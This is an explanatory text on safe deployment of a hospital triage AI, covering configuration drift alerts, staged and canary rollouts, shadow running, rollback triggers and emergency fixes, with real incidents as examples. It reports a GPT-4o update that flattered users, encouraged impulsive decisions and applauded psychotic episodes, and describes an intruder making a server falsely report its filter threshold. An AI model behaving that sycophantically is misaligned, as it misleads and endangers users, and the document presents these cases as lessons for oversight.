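At the higher threshold the filter would miss 79 of the dangerous replies instead of 12, more than six times as many. On Friday evening the hospital is short of nurses, and an engineer who has not seen the record uses a forgotten maintenance command to set 0.98 on all eight servers. At 17:43, within a minute, the drift program alerts the whole team:

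| Drift alert, Friday 17:43 | Approved | Running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight file | `4be1` | `4be1` | Match |
| Second weight file | `a07c` | `a07c` | Match |
| Chat template | `91c7` | `91c7` | Match |
| Settings in memory | `0f6b` | `d81c` | **Drift** |
| Reply-filter threshold | 0.80 | 0.98 | **Drift** |

A check on the weights alone would have found nothing wrong all weekend. The program can also restore the approved value of 0.80 automatically, unless Chloe has recorded an emergency override. The company should then remove the maintenance command, because the engineer has shown that servers still accept settings from outside the signed file.

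A check every minute can miss a change that lasts 20 seconds, so the servers should also log each change as it happens. An intruder who controls a server could make it report a threshold of 0.80 while using 0.98. To detect this, the company can regularly send a test reply with a known score of about 0.9 through the filter and confirm that the filter withholds it. The drift program needs its own administrator and read-only access to the servers, and an alarm should also go off if the program stops reporting.

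### Faults that reviewers approved

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes. The company's API, through which other developers use the same models, was unaffected. Drift detection would not have helped, because the settings that caused the problems were the approved ones.

| Change | Time live | Checks before release | Why they did not prevent the fault |
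|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Internal tests found slightly lower intelligence and much less delay | Anthropic accepted a trade-off that users disliked |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions to save time | 26 March to 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, use by staff | A bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
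| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing | The chosen tests showed no loss, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The bug in the second change made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn after the idle period, instead of only once. Users saw it forget why it had made its edits. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff, and finding the cause took more than a week. The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from normal variation in feedback.

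The third change is the most relevant to Ben because it shows that one reasonable-looking sentence in a prompt can have a large effect. Anthropic found this effect by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and rerunning the tests. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with *soak periods* in which the change runs for a while before wider release.

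In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot excessively agreeable. It withdrew the update three days later. FXStreet (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite this warning because users who tried it had reacted well. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the model's responses encouraged impulsive decisions and, in one experiment, applauded acute psychotic episodes. OpenAI attributed the fault to the combined effect of several training adjustments.

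The final decision was the check that failed here. Users' approval was a poor measure of this fault because people often enjoy flattery. The triage-7 company could require a written answer to any doubt a reviewer raises before release, even if every score is above its minimum.

### Staged rollout

If reviewers will sometimes approve a bad change, the company has to limit how many people it reaches. Practice PS.4, which Booth and colleagues added in the draft of SSDF version 1.2, deals with this in four tasks:

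| Task | What the draft suggests | What it could mean for triage-7 |
|---|---|---|
| PS.4.1 | Test releases in conditions like the customer's | Ben uses the hospital's real settings in his tests |
| PS.4.2 | Release in stages, with built-in waiting times for feedback | Chloe starts with one server |
| PS.4.3 | Return automatically to the last known good configuration; prevent unauthorized returns to vulnerable versions | The servers go back to an approved bundle that is still safe |
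| PS.4.4 | Keep the update system reliable when it is overloaded | A server retries a failed download |

The draft leaves stage sizes, waiting times and the definition of a failed update to each company. It says customers should preferably control updates to both the software and its configuration, and suggests letting them mark which systems are critical and which can safely be updated early. The hospital might choose its prescription-renewal desk for early updates and have its emergency department updated last.

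The first small stage is called a *canary release*. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and a faulty setting is live for one hour:

- at 1% of users, 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 hour = 100,000 user-hours of exposure;
- at all users, 10,000,000 × 1 hour = 10,000,000 user-hours.

The canary reduces exposure a hundredfold, which leaves more time to detect a fault. A fault that ran for 16 hours, as Grok's did in July, would cause 1,600,000 user-hours of exposure at the 1% stage. With all users exposed, it would reach that total in just under ten minutes.

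A canary rollout works only if the canary is separate from everything else. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change to a system that mainly managed low-priority work. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) explains that the same system also managed some production work, so requests to one model's API failed more often for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search had more errors for about 35 minutes. OpenAI limited the damage by rolling back quickly.

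A canary can also be too small to reveal anything. If a new version mishandles 1% of urgent messages, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the company needs about 300 urgent messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A hospital that receives 1,000 a month would send that many in nine days. One server in eight would need about 72 days, far longer than anyone will wait.

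For triage-8, the company can get around this with *shadow running*, in which the new version receives copies of all the messages but nobody acts on its answers. Nurses continue to use triage-7's labels, and Ben looks at every message on which the two versions disagree. He should also check a sample on which they agree, since both could be wrong. The rollout could then go as follows:

1. Triage-8 runs in shadow for nine days.
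2. One of the eight servers uses it for two days, for low-risk clinics only.
3. Four servers use it for two more days.
4. All eight servers use it, and triage-7 stays ready for a month.

Releasing to staff first can serve as an earlier rollout stage if the product suits them. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored use inside OpenAI revealed behaviour in a long-running model that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and later restored part of it.

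Changes to prompts and other settings should also go through stages, though usually shorter ones, because a new prompt can alter every answer as easily as new weights can.

### Returning to the last good version

An automatic rollback needs a trigger. Crashes and error codes are easy to count, but they can miss failures like Grok's July incident, when the servers produced fluent replies throughout. For triage-8, Chloe could also watch the shares of messages marked "urgent" and replies withheld by the filter. If triage-7 usually marks 8% of messages as urgent and the canary marks 3% over several hundred similar messages, the servers should return to triage-7 without waiting for her.

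They should restore the whole bundle, including the prompt, because Ben never tested triage-7's weights with triage-8's prompt. The company also needs a way to reverse any database changes made by the new version, so it should practise a rollback in advance.

Attackers can also abuse automatic rollback. Suppose triage-7 fixed a known flaw in triage-6's container. An attacker who can make triage-7 crash repeatedly could trigger a rollback to triage-6 and then exploit the flaw. The servers should therefore roll back only to versions that the gate would admit today, which rules out triage-6 once it is on the gate's list of refused releases.

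### When a fix is urgent

These procedures can do harm when they delay a fix. If triage-7 is marking chest pain as "routine", seven servers keep making that mistake while the correction runs on only one. Insisting on nine days of shadow running first would prolong the risk to patients for the sake of procedure.

In most emergencies, however, Chloe can roll back or switch off a feature within minutes, without a new version. The company can also approve some changes in advance. For example, Chloe could lower the reply-filter threshold as far as 0.6 by herself for up to 24 hours, but she would always need Ben's approval to raise it above 0.8. Her power to lower it is limited because a lower threshold would send more replies to nurses, who would struggle to find the urgent cases if the filter withheld every reply.

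Review would also add little to the delay in the incidents above. Grok's July fault lasted 16 hours and GPT-4o's lasted three days. A 15-minute review would lengthen a 16-hour incident by less than 2%, whereas noticing the fault at midnight could have saved most of the night. Hasty prompt edits are also risky, since Anthropic's length limit caused problems even after weeks of testing.

If every available version has the same fault and the hospital cannot switch the service off, the company has to release a new version quickly. It can use the gate's emergency override and still run a canary release for perhaps ten minutes. A canary that short can catch a repair that marks every message as routine, though it will not reveal a rare mistake.
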